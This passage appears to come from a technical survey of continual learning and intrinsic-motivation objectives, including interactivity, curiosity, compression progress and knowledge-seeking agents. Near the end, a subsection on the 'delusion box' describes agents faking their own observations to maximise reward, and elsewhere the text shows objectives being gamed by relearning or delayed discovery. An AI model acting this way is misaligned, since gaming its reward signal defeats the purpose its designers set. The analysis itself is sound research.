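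- **The score.** Researchers usually compare the agent's expected total reward with that of the best policy. Bowling and Elelimy propose *hindsight rationality* instead.
- **The test problems.** Most standard problems start again after each attempt. Bowling and Elelimy want problems that never restart, though they do not propose any.

Part of their argument is true by definition. They say the term "continual learning" implies that no fixed policy should be optimal, but this defines a kind of problem without showing that real problems are of that kind. Their point about repetition is stronger. Someone who has read a sentence can never return to not having read it, and an agent that is part of its world cannot restart the world to estimate how well a policy does on average.

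Hindsight rationality judges an agent only in the situations it actually gets into. A *deviation* $\phi$ is a systematic change to the agent's policies, such as "always use the winter rule". At each time $t$, let $G_t$ be the reward the agent can expect over some future period, with later rewards counting for less, and let $G_t^{\phi}$ be what it could expect from the same situation if it applied the deviation. The regret for not deviating is the average difference:

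$$\rho(\phi) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(G_t^{\phi} - G_t\right).$$

An agent is hindsight rational with respect to a chosen set of deviations if, in every environment, none of them leaves it with lasting regret. Bowling and Elelimy say that when the deviations are fixed policies, an agent that makes no assumptions about its environment must learn continually to meet this standard.

The argument depends on the words "whatever the environment". In the two-season world, an agent that always uses the summer rule has no regret for not always using the winter rule, since both are wrong half the time. It meets the standard in this world even when seasons last 100 steps and relearning would cut its errors by four fifths. It fails the standard overall only because it would do badly in some other world, such as one where winter came and never ended. The argument therefore supports endless learning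 as insurance for an agent that cannot rule out such worlds, but it does not show that endless learning is best in the world the agent is in.

One objection is that nobody can know what a deviation would have earned. Bowling and Elelimy answer that an agent can estimate this from its own experience if it chooses its policies with enough randomness. Another objection is that an agent that had followed the deviation all along would have reached different situations. They reply that they deliberately ask what the agent would prefer in the situations it did reach.

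Under this measure, a robot's average regret falls to zero even if it drives off a cliff in its first minute, because no policy could earn any reward from where it ends up. Bowling and Elelimy concede that the measure cannot rank agents, because different agents end up in different situations. They recommend it for judging whether an agent adapts well to its circumstances. Agents that can do themselves permanent harm also need to be judged by a separate standard.

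### Evidence from trained networks

A neural network that should keep learning may suffer from *loss of plasticity*, gradually becoming worse at learning new problems as it trains on one after another. This can happen even when the network has plenty of capacity. Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues drew wide attention to the problem in a 2024 paper in *Nature* and proposed *continual backpropagation*, which keeps replacing a few little-used units with new ones. Loss of plasticity is a reason to improve training methods, but it does not show that an agent with a good fixed policy should keep training.

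Later research has focused on what a network should keep when its task changes. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (Lanzillota, Samiei and colleagues, 2026) compares two extremes, a *retaining* agent that trains on data from every task so far and a *restarting* agent that erases its network at the start of each task and trains only on current data. Both make the same number of updates and use the same amount of data in each.

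The retaining agent usually has a head start, but if the tasks conflict, it ends up with a compromise that is worse for the current task. The restarting agent loses more at first and catches up later. The *critical task duration* is the length of task at which the two do equally well:

$$N_{\max} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{restart}} - \Delta_{\text{retain}}}{I},$$

where each $\Delta$ is the total error an agent accumulates on a task before it settles, beyond the error it settles at, and $I$ is how much worse the retaining agent is once both have settled. Suppose restarting costs 10 errors per task and retaining costs 2, but the retaining agent then makes 0.1 more errors per step. The critical duration is 80 steps, and on longer tasks it is better to start afresh. If the compromise costs nothing, there is no such duration.

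| Tasks | Restarting agent | Retaining agent |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of ten classes, 2004–2014 | 46.5% | 68.1% |
| Five unrelated image collections | 47.0% | 43.0% |
| Ten simulated robot-arm tasks | 51.4% | 27.4% |

The figures are average accuracy over the agent's lifetime, or average success rate for the robot arm. Retaining improved results on the photographs, whose subjects changed gradually, and worsened them where the tasks had little in common. When Lanzillota and colleagues made each photograph task four times as long, the retaining agent's lead fell from about 22 percentage points to 10 but did not disappear. This agrees with their theory, because the compromise barely reduced performance on these tasks.

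These experiments bear only indirectly on whether an agent may stop learning, since both agents learn throughout. They also don't test the effect of limited memory, because the retaining agent can store all its past data. The restarting agent, for its part, is told when each task begins. The experiments do show that an agent that remembers everything, but has to fit all its experience into a single answer, can do worse than one that remembers nothing. Lanzillota and colleagues also tested an agent that trains only on a window of recent tasks, and it beat both the retaining and restarting agents when the tasks drifted in a controlled way.

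Another option is to divide the agent. Anand and Precup (2026), in *Permanent and Transient Representations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the value of each situation as the sum of two parts:

$$V(s) = V^{(P)}(s) + V^{(T)}(s).$$

The *permanent* part learns slowly and holds what is true in general, like a map of a city. The *transient* part learns quickly and corrects the permanent part for current circumstances, such as a closed road. In the large experiments, the permanent part is a neural network, and the transient part is a table that stores corrections for particular observations and discards the least recently used ones.

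Anand and Precup analyze a simpler version in which both parts are weighted sums of fixed features. They prove that the expected updates lead the permanent part to a single set of weights. The transient part would settle at different weights for each task, so it has to change whenever the task does. The proof assumes that the agent's policy is fixed, that tasks come at random from an unchanging collection, and that the agent can tell when the task changes. Under those conditions, much of what the agent knows can stop changing while a smaller part keeps adapting.

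In one test, the agent had to choose the right action for each kind of image, and the right actions changed every 100,000 steps without warning. The divided agent recovered quickly after each change, while a conventional network recovered slowly. Adding continual backpropagation to the conventional network made no difference, which suggests that a network can keep its ability to learn and still learn too slowly. In Craftax-Classic, a survival game with 22 achievements, the divided agent reached a score of 15 within 150 million steps, while the conventional network needed more than 200 million. Because the game's rules do not change, this result is evidence of how fast an agent learns in a complicated world, but it doesn't show whether the agent should ever stop learning.

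In one set of Go experiments, the best program combined fixed long-term weights with short-term weights that it kept learning during play. Koop reports that David Silver tested three programs on a nine-by-nine board against GnuGo, a standard opponent, at its weakest level. The program with only long-term weights won 5 percent of its games, the one with only short-term weights won 18 percent, and the one with both won 32 percent.

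### Test worlds that never run out

Most benchmarks for continual learning take an ordinary dataset and change it abruptly. For example, a network learns to recognize handwritten digits, and then the experimenter scrambles the pixels of every image in a new way. In *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024) object that such changes are unnatural and that a large enough network soon has all the capacity it can use. Even an agent with unlimited memory has to learn each new scrambling, so these tests do not isolate the effect of limited capacity. Kumar and colleagues propose two requirements for a better test world.

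The first is that extra capacity should keep paying. If $\mathcal{L}(c)$ is the lowest prediction error that any agent of capacity $c$ can achieve, it should shrink in proportion to a power of the capacity:

$$\mathcal{L}(c) = \Theta\!\left(\frac{1}{c^k}\right),$$

where $\Theta$ means "up to constant factors". With $k = 1$, ten times the capacity cuts the error to about a tenth, however large the agent already is. Kumar and colleagues call this having no diminishing returns, but the name is misleading. Going from an error of 1 to 0.1 is a much bigger gain than going from 0.1 to 0.01. What the requirement rules out is a world where the error shrinks exponentially, so that a moderately large agent has almost nothing left to gain.

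The other requirement is that the best agent of any finite capacity should never stop learning. In symbols, if $X_{t+1}$ is the next observation and $U_t$ is the agent state, then

$$\limsup_{t \to \infty}\; \mathbb{I}(X_{t+1};\, U_{t+1} \mid U_t) > 0,$$

which means that the agent never stops taking in new information from what it observes. This definition needs no basis, but it is very broad. An agent that records the latest of a series of fair coin flips takes in one new bit at every step forever, although the record tells it nothing about the next flip. The requirement is therefore interesting only because it concerns the best agent, and coin flips give the best agent no reason to record anything.

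Kumar and colleagues show that an agent loses something by stopping learning if each new observation keeps providing information about the future that the frozen agent lacks. But an agent with a full memory also loses something by continuing, because it has to discard old information to make room. They acknowledge that the two losses can be equal. For example, an agent with room for only one of a thousand equally useful facts gains nothing by swapping it for another. Endless learning helps when some information is more useful now than it will be later, such as the rule for the current season.

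They suggest *Rule 110*, an elementary cellular automaton that can run any program, as an example of a suitable world. The agent sees only some of the cells and has to predict what it will see next. In their experiment, deeper networks made smaller errors, roughly as the first requirement demands. This is a promising test, but a world that can run any program may still be as easy to predict as a pattern that alternates between two states. The simulations also used a finite row of cells joined at the ends, so its pattern must eventually repeat, and a large enough agent could learn the whole cycle and stop learning.

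A simulator that met both requirements would let researchers compare methods for endless learning on small problems that need little compute. They could not use it to find out whether driving a car or running a power grid requires endless learning, because its designers would have built that need into it. Lewandowski and colleagues instead put the need into the agent's objective, which is to maximize a quantity called interactivity. An agent can maximize interactivity only by continuing to learn.

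## Interactivity: an objective that rewards learning new predictions

Lewandowski and colleagues give their agent an *intrinsic objective*, a quantity that it computes from its own experience and maximizes without external reward. This objective, interactivity, is high when the agent's future behaviour is complicated but easy to predict from its past.

### Complex but predictable behaviour

At each step $t$ the agent receives an input $x_t$ and produces an output $y_t$. Its behaviour $b_t$ is the pair of them, so the word covers what happens to the agent as well as what it does. Its interactivity over the next $T$ steps is

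$$\mathbb{I}_T = K(b_{t:t+T-1}) - K(b_{t:t+T-1} \mid b_{0:t-1}),$$

where $K$ is algorithmic complexity. The first term is the complexity of the future behaviour from scratch, and the second is its complexity given the whole past. The difference is the number of bits that knowing the past saves.

Three possible futures of 1,000 bits show what this rewards. The figures leave out the few bits that each program needs for basic instructions.

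| Next 1,000 bits | Complexity from scratch | Complexity given the past | Interactivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | near 0 | near 0 | near 0 |
| Fresh coin flips | about 1,000 | about 1,000 | near 0 |
| A copy of 1,000 coin flips from the past | about 1,000 | near 0 | about 1,000 |

If each copied bit has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, a program given the past still needs about 470 bits to correct the errors, so interactivity drops to about 530. The digits of π score near zero because their complexity is low even without the past.

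Interactivity is closely related to *algorithmic mutual information*, the amount of description that two strings share. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the standard formula, $K(x) + K(y) - K(x, y)$, and notes that it is roughly symmetric, so the past contains about as much information about the future as the future does about the past. An agent with a simple past therefore cannot have high interactivity. If its history is a million zeros, a couple of dozen bits are enough to describe that history, and the agent's interactivity cannot be much higher than that, whatever it does next.

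Older measures of how much the past reveals about the future use Shannon's information theory, which needs a probability distribution. Lewandowski and colleagues prefer algorithmic complexity because an agent produces only one sequence in its lifetime. Grünwald and Vitányi show, however, that the expected algorithmic mutual information of two strings is close to Shannon's version, so the choice matters less on average.

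Lewandowski and colleagues also propose an *interactivity thesis*: "Interactivity measures a capability for continually adaptive behaviour." They argue that an agent with low interactivity either behaves simply, so it has few behaviours to choose from, or behaves in complicated ways that its past doesn't help predict, so it is not using its experience. They speculate that an agent that can sustain a given level of interactivity has enough capacity to learn any behaviour with that level or less, including the behaviour that earns the most reward.

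They call this a thesis instead of a hypothesis because it is speculative and philosophical, and they don't try to prove it. The third future in the table is one reason to doubt it, since an agent could score about 1,000 just by replaying a recording.

### More capacity allows more interactivity

Their first theorem puts the highest interactivity an agent can achieve between two limits that both rise with its capacity $C$:

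$$\alpha\, C - O(1) \;<\; \max \mathbb{I}_T \;\le\; C + O(1).$$

Here $\alpha$ is a fraction below 1, and $O(1)$ is a constant that does not depend on the agent. The upper limit holds only if capacity means roughly the number of bits needed to describe the agent, including its rules and everything in its memory.

Interactivity is at most about $C$. Knowing the past cannot save more bits than it takes to describe the agent's future behaviour, so interactivity cannot exceed the complexity of that behaviour. That complexity is at most about $C$, because anyone with a complete description of the agent can run it and print everything it will do. An agent that can be described in 500 bits cannot produce behaviour whose shortest description is 1,000 bits.

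For the lower limit, Lewandowski and colleagues describe an agent that stores part of its history and uses the rest of its capacity to simulate a smaller agent. It goes through every possible future and picks the next output leading to a future that is hard to describe from scratch but easy to describe given the stored history. They concede that this takes a lot of computation, but argue that it is possible if $\alpha$ is small enough.

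A much simpler agent, which stores $n$ random bits and outputs them over and over, also works. After one full pass, its past contains the whole loop, so its interactivity over the next $n$ steps is close to $n$. Besides the bits, it only has to store a short program and its place in the loop, and the place takes 20 bits for a loop of a million bits. The highest possible interactivity is therefore very close to the agent's capacity, as long as the horizon is long enough. Over a horizon of 1,000 steps, an agent that outputs one bit per step and receives no inputs can't have an interactivity much above 1,000, however large it is.

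#### When the agent also has inputs

The upper limit is false in general. Its proof assumes that the agent generates the whole behaviour sequence, but the sequence also includes inputs. Suppose an agent with one bit of memory always outputs zero while it watches a looping tape of a million coin flips. After the tape has played once, the agent's past contains everything needed to predict the next pass. The agent's interactivity over that pass is about a million, even though it stores almost nothing and its output never changes.

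A rule from *Algorithmic Statistics* suggests how to repair it. If a program computes one string from another, the new string can share more information with a third string than the original did, but only by about the length of the program. (*Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* credits Leonid Levin with the first results of this kind.) An agent's future behaviour is what one gets by running the agent on its future inputs. Leaving out small error terms, we then have

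$$\mathbb{I}_T \;\lesssim\; I(\text{future inputs} : \text{past behaviour}) + C.$$

For the agent watching the tape, the first term is about a million. If an agent sees only its own actions, it has no outside inputs, so the first term disappears and the original limit holds. The limit also holds if the inputs are pure noise, because the past then doesn't help predict them. But most agents have partly predictable inputs, and for them a high score may reflect the world more than the agent's capacity.

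### A version the agent can compute

No agent could maximize interactivity as defined so far, because no program can compute algorithmic complexity in general. Lewandowski and colleagues note that one can compute it for a finite automaton by searching through all programs, but the search takes more resources than the automaton has. Finzi and colleagues object that algorithmic complexity assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. A limited agent therefore needs a measure of what is complicated for that agent.

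Lewandowski and colleagues use the agent's own prediction errors. They add a predictor $v$ with parameters $\theta$, which estimates the agent's total future behaviour and gives less weight to later steps:

$$v(b_t; \theta) \approx b_{t+1} + \gamma\, b_{t+2} + \gamma^2\, b_{t+3} + \cdots,$$

where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. The agent cannot wait forever to check this estimate, so it uses the *temporal difference error*, which compares each estimate with the one it makes a step later:

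$$\delta_{t}(\theta) = b_{t} + \gamma\, v(b_{t}; \theta) - v(b_{t-1}; \theta).$$

Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.5 and the predictor's estimate is 10. The next behaviour is 4, and the new estimate for everything after it is 8. The original estimate should have been $4 + 0.5 \times 8 = 8$, so the error is $-2$ and the squared error is 4.

*Agent-relative interactivity* compares two copies of the predictor over the same stretch of future behaviour. One copy stays frozen, while the other keeps learning after every step:

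$$\hat{\mathbb{I}}_T = \sum_{\text{next } T \text{ steps}} \left( \delta^2_{\text{frozen}} - \delta^2_{\text{updated}} \right).$$

Suppose the frozen copy's squared errors over three steps are 4, 5 and 6, and the updated copy's are 4, 2 and 1. The totals are 15 and 7, so the agent-relative interactivity is 8. Both copies start with the same error because the updated copy has had nothing to learn from yet.

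#### What the frozen copy already knows

The first term in the original definition does not use the past, so its closest equivalent would be a frozen predictor with no experience. Lewandowski and colleagues instead freeze the predictor at its current parameters, which they describe as a convenient choice. The frozen copy then includes everything the agent has learned so far, which changes what the objective rewards.

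The agent that plays a loop of random bits has nearly the highest interactivity its capacity allows. But once its predictor has learned the loop, the frozen and updated copies both predict it perfectly, so the agent-relative score is zero. The original definition rewards a past that helps predict the future, even if the agent already knows the pattern. The agent-relative version rewards only what the agent can't yet predict but can learn to predict within the next $T$ steps.

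The two versions agree more closely about the other futures in the table. A predictor that has learned to expect zeros gains nothing from further zeros. Neither copy can predict fresh coin flips well, and the updated copy may do slightly worse because it keeps adjusting to noise, so the agent-relative score can be negative.

The measure also resembles epiplexity, which Finzi and colleagues estimate by the area between a learner's error curve and its final error. Agent-relative interactivity is more like the area between the starting error and the curve. Suppose a learner's error starts at 10 per step and drops to zero after one step. Over ten steps, the first area is 10 and the second is 90. If the error instead drops to zero after nine steps, the first area is 90 and the second is 10. An agent that maximizes agent-relative interactivity therefore prefers things it can learn quickly.

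### Training the policy

The agent needs a policy that leads it to such experiences. Lewandowski and colleagues assume that it has a model of what will follow from its actions, and train the policy by repeating these steps:

1. The policy and the model generate an imagined sequence of the next $T$ actions and observations.
2. A frozen copy of the predictor goes through the sequence, and the agent adds up its squared errors.
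3. Another copy goes through the same sequence but learns after each step, and the agent adds up its errors too.
4. The agent changes the policy's parameters slightly, in the direction that most increases the difference between the two totals.
5. The agent takes one real action with the new policy, and the real predictor learns from the result.

Step 4 is difficult because changing an action affects not only the error at that step but also what the updated copy learns, and therefore all of that copy's later errors. To find the best direction, the agent has to calculate how each change would affect the predictor's learning. Researchers call the result a *meta-gradient*. The policy learns behavior that the frozen copy predicts poorly but the updated copy predicts well.

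As a small example of the behaviour this produces, suppose each action is a number between $-2$ and 2, and $\gamma$ is zero, so the predictor only has to guess the next action. Its guess is a single number. After each action, the guess moves halfway towards that action.

| Guess at the start | Next three actions | Frozen total | Updated total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 2, 2 | 12 | 5.25 | 6.75 |
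| 0 | 2, −2, 2 | 12 | 19.25 | −7.25 |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −2, −2, −2 | 48 | 21 | 27 |

When the predictor predicts 0, the agent does well to choose 2 and stay there. Jumping between 2 and $-2$ is just as hard for the frozen copy to predict, but the updated copy adapts too slowly and does even worse. Once the predictor has learned to predict 2, the agent gains nothing by staying there and can gain a great deal by moving to $-2$, and once the predictor has learned that, by moving back.

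The score also depends on the size of the actions, since doubling every error multiplies the score by four. Without a limit, an agent could raise its score just by taking larger actions. Lewandowski and colleagues prevent this in their experiment by rescaling every action to a bounded range.

### Why the agent should not stop learning

According to their second theorem, an agent that maximizes agent-relative interactivity is limited by its finite capacity, and if it stops learning, it does worse than it could.

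For the claim about capacity, Lewandowski and colleagues reuse the argument of the first theorem, so they must get from prediction errors back to algorithmic complexity. They infer that if the frozen copy makes errors, the complexity of the behaviour must be close to the agent's capacity. This does not follow, because in the example above three actions of $-2$ cause a frozen error of 48, yet "$-2$ three times" is a very short description. A larger agent probably can score higher, because it can have a predictor that learns more in $T$ steps, but the proof does not establish this.

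The claim about learning is the more important one, and it is argued separately for the agent as an automaton, for its predictor and for its policy.

An automaton that has stopped learning, in the paper's sense, no longer changes its internal state. It responds to each input the same way forever, so its behaviour can be much less complex. Suppose an automaton has 1,000 states and two possible inputs. Describing how it moves between states takes 2,000 entries of about 10 bits each, or about 20,000 bits. If it is stuck in one state, describing its behaviour only requires its response to each of the two inputs.

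In this argument, an agent has stopped learning only if its internal state never changes. By this standard, the agent that plays a fixed loop is still learning, because it keeps track of its position in the loop. The argument therefore shows that an agent needs a working memory, which almost nobody would dispute, but not that it has to keep acquiring knowledge.

If the predictor stops updating, its frozen and updated copies are identical, so the score is exactly zero. This holds for every agent and every environment, but only because the objective measures the benefit of updating.

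It is less certain that the policy must keep changing. Lewandowski and colleagues argue that if the policy stops changing, the agent's actions follow a fixed pattern. The predictor could then converge to the best fixed prediction of that pattern, after which further updates would bring no benefit. But the predictor may be too simple to represent the pattern. In the example above, suppose a fixed policy repeats ten actions of 2 and ten of $-2$ forever. A predictor that holds one number can never learn this cycle, so it has to readjust after every switch. The policy therefore keeps scoring about 4.8 on average without changing, and it only needs enough memory to count to twenty.

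Whether the policy has to keep learning therefore depends on its size relative to the predictor's. If the predictor is large enough to learn whatever a fixed policy does, the policy must change. Otherwise, a fixed policy can keep giving the predictor more to learn.

Lewandowski and colleagues say that the theorem's two claims match the two requirements that Kumar and colleagues set for a big world simulator. The match is loose, because Kumar and colleagues required the lowest achievable prediction error to shrink in proportion to a power of the agent's capacity, which is more specific than being limited by capacity.

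They also defined learning as taking in information from an observation that the agent state did not already contain. Suppose an agent sees only its own actions and never acts at random. If its state includes its policy and its last action, the state already determines the next action, so observing that action provides no new information. By this definition the agent never learns, even while its predictor improves. If we count only the predictor's parameters as the agent state, each action can provide new information, and the agent does learn. Meinert and colleagues make the general point that whether a change counts as learning depends partly on which changing state we include in the description of the agent.

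### An experiment without an environment

Lewandowski and colleagues tested the objective on an agent of this kind. It has no external environment and observes only its last action, a list of 1,000 numbers. Its policy is a neural network that turns each action into the next. The agent plans ten steps ahead, and it doesn't need to learn a model of the world to do this because it controls everything it experiences.

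The predictor is *linear*, meaning that each output is a weighted sum of its inputs. It is linear because more complex predictors tend to be unstable when they learn from temporal difference errors. The policy has up to four layers and comes in two versions. One applies a function called ReLU between layers, which replaces negative numbers with zero and lets the network represent complicated relationships. The other, a *deep linear network*, omits this function.

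The deep linear policies sustained their interactivity, while the interactivity of the ReLU policies collapsed. The linear policy's actions looked like waves whose pattern kept changing, a more elaborate form of the back-and-forth movement in the example with one number. A fixed linear predictor could follow such a wave for a short time, but only one that kept learning could follow it for long. The ReLU policy's actions had no predictable structure, so the updated copy of the predictor had little to learn.

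In linear networks, widening the layers increased interactivity slightly. Adding layers increased it a lot but also made the score oscillate more.

The theorem about capacity does not quite describe these gains, because adding linear layers doesn't let a network store more complicated behaviour. Several linear layers in a row can only compute what a single linear layer of sufficient size could, since a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. Lewandowski and colleagues suggest that the extra layers let the network change its policy more quickly, which is a useful form of capacity in this task.

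Lewandowski and colleagues think the ReLU policies may have failed because of loss of plasticity, which linear networks avoid. But the setup favours linear policies in two other ways. A linear predictor may be unable to learn the patterns that a ReLU policy produces, even if another kind of predictor could. ReLU policies are also harder to train, because calculating the meta-gradient involves tracing the effects of each change through ten steps of a four-layer network, which is like training a network with 40 layers. They acknowledge that the resulting instability could explain part of the difference. The experiment shows that this training method works with linear networks and fails with ReLU networks, but not that nonlinear agents in general are bad at continual learning.

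Another obstacle is the amount of computation required. They estimate that it grows in proportion to the horizon and to the square of the network's depth, so doubling both multiplies it by eight. An agent that planned 100 steps ahead with a 40-layer network would need about 1,000 times as much computation as the largest one they tested. They suggest approximations that need less computation but did not try them. In an external environment, the agent would also need to learn either to model its surroundings or to estimate its interactivity directly.

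Interactivity is also hard to evaluate. Researchers usually freeze a trained agent before they test it, but a frozen agent scores zero on interactivity by definition. Settings such as step sizes are hard to choose fairly, because those that work well in a short trial may fail over a long run. The results include error bars but no statistical tests.

*The World Is Bigger!* was a spotlight paper at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. As of December 2026, no independent replication or follow-up experiment appears to be public. Replication should be easy, since Lewandowski and colleagues have released their code and say the experiments take less than a day on a modern graphics processor.

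## Other objectives that reward learning, and how they fail

Interactivity is one answer to what an agent should seek when nobody gives it a reward. Researchers have proposed others since about 1990. Some reward the agent for learning, while others reward it for having control over its surroundings or for keeping its experience predictable.

### Surprise and the noisy screen

The simplest proposal is to reward an agent for its own prediction errors, so that it seeks out whatever it doesn't yet understand. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, gave their agents the reward

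$$r_t = -\log p(\phi(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t, a_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the agent's observation, $a_t$ is its action, and $\phi(x_{t+1})$ is a compact summary of the next observation. The reward is large when the agent gave a low probability to what happened next.

Rewarding an agent for its prediction errors requires only a predictor, and it can work well. Agents trained this way outscored random players in at least 70 percent of Atari games, even though they received no reward for points. In Breakout, the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, and running out of lives restores the full wall. The agents had seen the full wall many times and could predict it, so it earned them little reward and they tried to stay alive.

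Rewarding an agent for its prediction errors causes trouble when outcomes are random, because even a perfect predictor keeps making errors. Burda and colleagues tested this in a maze of nine rooms with a reward only in the last. Agents that sought only this reward never found it, while agents that also sought prediction errors usually learned to reach it every time. When Burda and colleagues added a television and an action that changed the channel at random, the agents that sought prediction errors learned far more slowly, although some eventually reached the goal consistently.

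Burda and colleagues add that a weak predictor or a partial view can cause the same problem even in a world with no randomness. This matters for an embedded agent because it will meet many processes that it is too small to predict, so much of the world may look to it like a noisy screen.

One attempted remedy was to ignore whatever the agent's actions do not affect. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) explains that this fails when the agent has a remote control for the TV, because its own button presses then cause the noise. An older remedy, from 1991, was to reward the agent only for errors that shrink over time.

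### Compression progress

That remedy came from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who had himself used prediction error as a reward in 1990. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, gives it a general form. Let $C(p, h)$ be the number of bits that a compressor $p$ needs to encode the agent's history $h$. When the agent improves its compressor, it receives the reward

$$r = C(p_{\text{old}}, h) - C(p_{\text{new}}, h).$$

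If the history took 10,000 bits to encode before the improvement and takes 7,000 after it, the reward is 3,000. Discovering Newton's law of gravity would earn a large reward, because the law takes only a few symbols to write down and shortens the description of every falling apple.

Suppose an agent can watch one of three screens, each of which shows frames of 100 bits. The table gives illustrative figures per frame.

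| What the screen shows | Bits needed before practice | Bits needed after practice | Initial reward for prediction error | Reward for compression progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static noise | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| A pattern the agent has learned | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A new pattern it can learn | 60 | 10 | 60 | 50 |

An agent that seeks prediction errors picks the noise, while one that seeks compression progress picks the new pattern. Schmidhuber's agent would find constant darkness as boring as static because, like the learned pattern, it offers no further compression progress. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), which rewards cumulative improvement in prediction error, uses a test world that also combines noise with learnable patterns. Half of a 30-by-30 grid is predictable, while every visit to the other half shows 200 new random bits. The best possible prediction there is 0.5 for each bit,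 which leaves an error of $\sqrt{200} \times 0.5$, about 7.07, however long the agent trains.

Schmidhuber concedes that an ideal agent with an outside goal would discover for itself when curiosity is useful. He argues that a limited agent should have curiosity built in, because outside rewards may be rare and it lacks the resources to discover the value of exploring from scratch. His argument assumes that a better explanation of the past helps with later tasks, and he sets aside the possibility that curiosity could harm the agent.

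Measuring compression progress is hard for an agent with little memory. The old and new compressors have to encode the same data, which Schmidhuber wants to be the agent's entire history. He estimates that half of a human brain's capacity could store a lifetime of input at about 100,000 bits per second. Even if an agent had that much room, it would have to retest its compressor on a growing record. He lists ways to measure progress with less computation among the open problems.

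Testing only on recent data would take fewer resources, but it would let the agent earn the same reward repeatedly. If an agent has room for only one of two patterns, and learning either one saves 1,000 bits on recent data, it can switch between them forever and earn 1,000 bits each time it relearns the one it forgot. Testing on the full history prevents this, because each gain on one pattern comes with a similar loss on the other, but an embedded agent cannot keep a record of its full history.

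Using the full history also has the problem of rewarding later discoveries more. Suppose a law saves one bit per observation. An agent that finds it after 1,000 observations gets a reward of about 1,000 bits, while one that finds it after a million gets about a million. Unless later rewards count for less, the agent can gain by delaying a decisive experiment.

One of Schmidhuber's variants also includes computing time by adding the logarithm of the compressor's running time to its length. Saving one bit then counts as much as halving the running time. But choosing actions remains difficult, because the reward from any source shrinks as the agent learns, and standard reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee the best behaviour in that situation. The optimal planner he describes is a version of AIXI, which no computer can run.

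### Knowledge-seeking agents

Another approach starts from an ideal Bayesian reasoner, rather than a limited compressor, and removes its outside reward. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) does this with an agent that needs no teacher because its only goal is to explore its world. The first version sought observations with high entropy. This works well in a deterministic world, where the agent can be unsure what it will see only if its hypotheses disagree. But noise distracts this agent too, as *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) points out.

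Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, solved this by maximizing expected information gain. In the notation used earlier for AIXI, the value of a plan is

$$V = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h_{<t}) \sum_{e_{t:m}} \nu(e_{t:m} \mid h_{<t}, a_{t:m})\, \log_2 \frac{\nu(e_{t:m} \mid h_{<t}, a_{t:m})}{\xi(e_{t:m} \mid h_{<t}, a_{t:m})}.$$

This measures how much the hypotheses $\nu$ differ from their weighted average $\xi$. It also equals the amount by which the agent expects its uncertainty about the true environment to fall.

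Suppose an agent has two equally likely hypotheses and two buttons. Under one hypothesis, button A always turns a lamp on, and under the other it never does. Under both, button B turns each of three lamps on or off at random. Pressing B produces three bits of entropy but no information about which hypothesis is true, while pressing A produces one bit of each. An entropy-seeking agent therefore presses B, and an information-seeking agent presses A. After one press, that agent knows which hypothesis is true, so pressing A again would give it no more information.

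Orseau and colleagues proved that their knowledge-seeking agent learns to predict even the consequences of actions it doesn't take. If the agent starts with 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, it can expect to gain at most 10 bits over its lifetime, so the information still available must eventually shrink towards zero. When no plan is expected to yield more information, the hypotheses that still have weight must all predict the same results for every plan. AIXI has no such guarantee, because it may never test an action that it wrongly believes to be disastrous. A knowledge-seeking agent will eventually test that action if it might learn something from it, once better sources of information have run out.

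A knowledge-seeking agent doesn't have to divide its time between exploring and collecting rewards, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes. An agent with outside rewards can still seek knowledge some of the time. Tor Lattimore's *BayesExp*, for example, explores when the information it expects to gain is above a threshold, and otherwise pursues reward. Leike and Hutter proved that, if rewards in the distant future count for little enough, a version of this agent loses less and less reward on average compared with the best policy.

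These results assume that the true environment is among the hypotheses and that the agent has unlimited computing power. Leike and Hutter found that near-optimal knowledge-seeking policies are limit computable, like some reflective oracles. A knowledge-seeking agent also values every bit of information equally, whether it concerns the cause of a disease or the arrangement of pebbles on a beach.

#### An agent that can fake its inputs

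In 2011, Mark Ring and Orseau imagined giving several kinds of agent a *delusion box*, a device that lets an agent replace its observations with any others it chooses. An agent that seeks reward would set the box to show the highest possible reward forever, and one that seeks correct predictions would set it to show something trivially predictable. Ring and Orseau concluded that only the knowledge-seeking agent would have no use for the box, because it can't learn anything new from inputs it has written itself.

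The box is a reasonable model of an embedded agent's situation, because the agent's sensors are part of the world it can change. A robot can cover its camera or point it at a picture. An objective that depends only on observations may therefore reward the agent for changing what it sees without changing anything else.

The knowledge-seeking agent resists this because it has unlimited computing power and already knows what any program it writes will display. A limited agent lacks this knowledge, so it could program the box to show an endless series of new, easily learned patterns and keep making compression progress while learning nothing about the world outside. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* argues that an agent can avoid deluding itself if its utility depends on its model of the environment instead of its observations. Such an agent could see that a fake display doesn't change the environment.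 This removes the direct incentive to fake the inputs, but how well it works depends on how good the model is.

### Predictive information and empowerment

The next two measures concern how strongly one part of an agent's experience depends on another. *Predictive information* is the mutual information between the past and the future of a series of observations. *Complexity Through Nonextensivity* gives the formula

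$$I_{\text{pred}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{P(\text{future} \mid \text{past})}{P(\text{future})}\right] = H(\text{past}) + H(\text{future}) - H(\text{past}, \text{future}).$$

Like interactivity, this measure is zero for fresh coin flips and high for a copy of earlier flips. Bialek and Tishby's *Predictive Information* explains that any part of the entropy that grows in proportion to time cancels out, so noise adds nothing to the measure.

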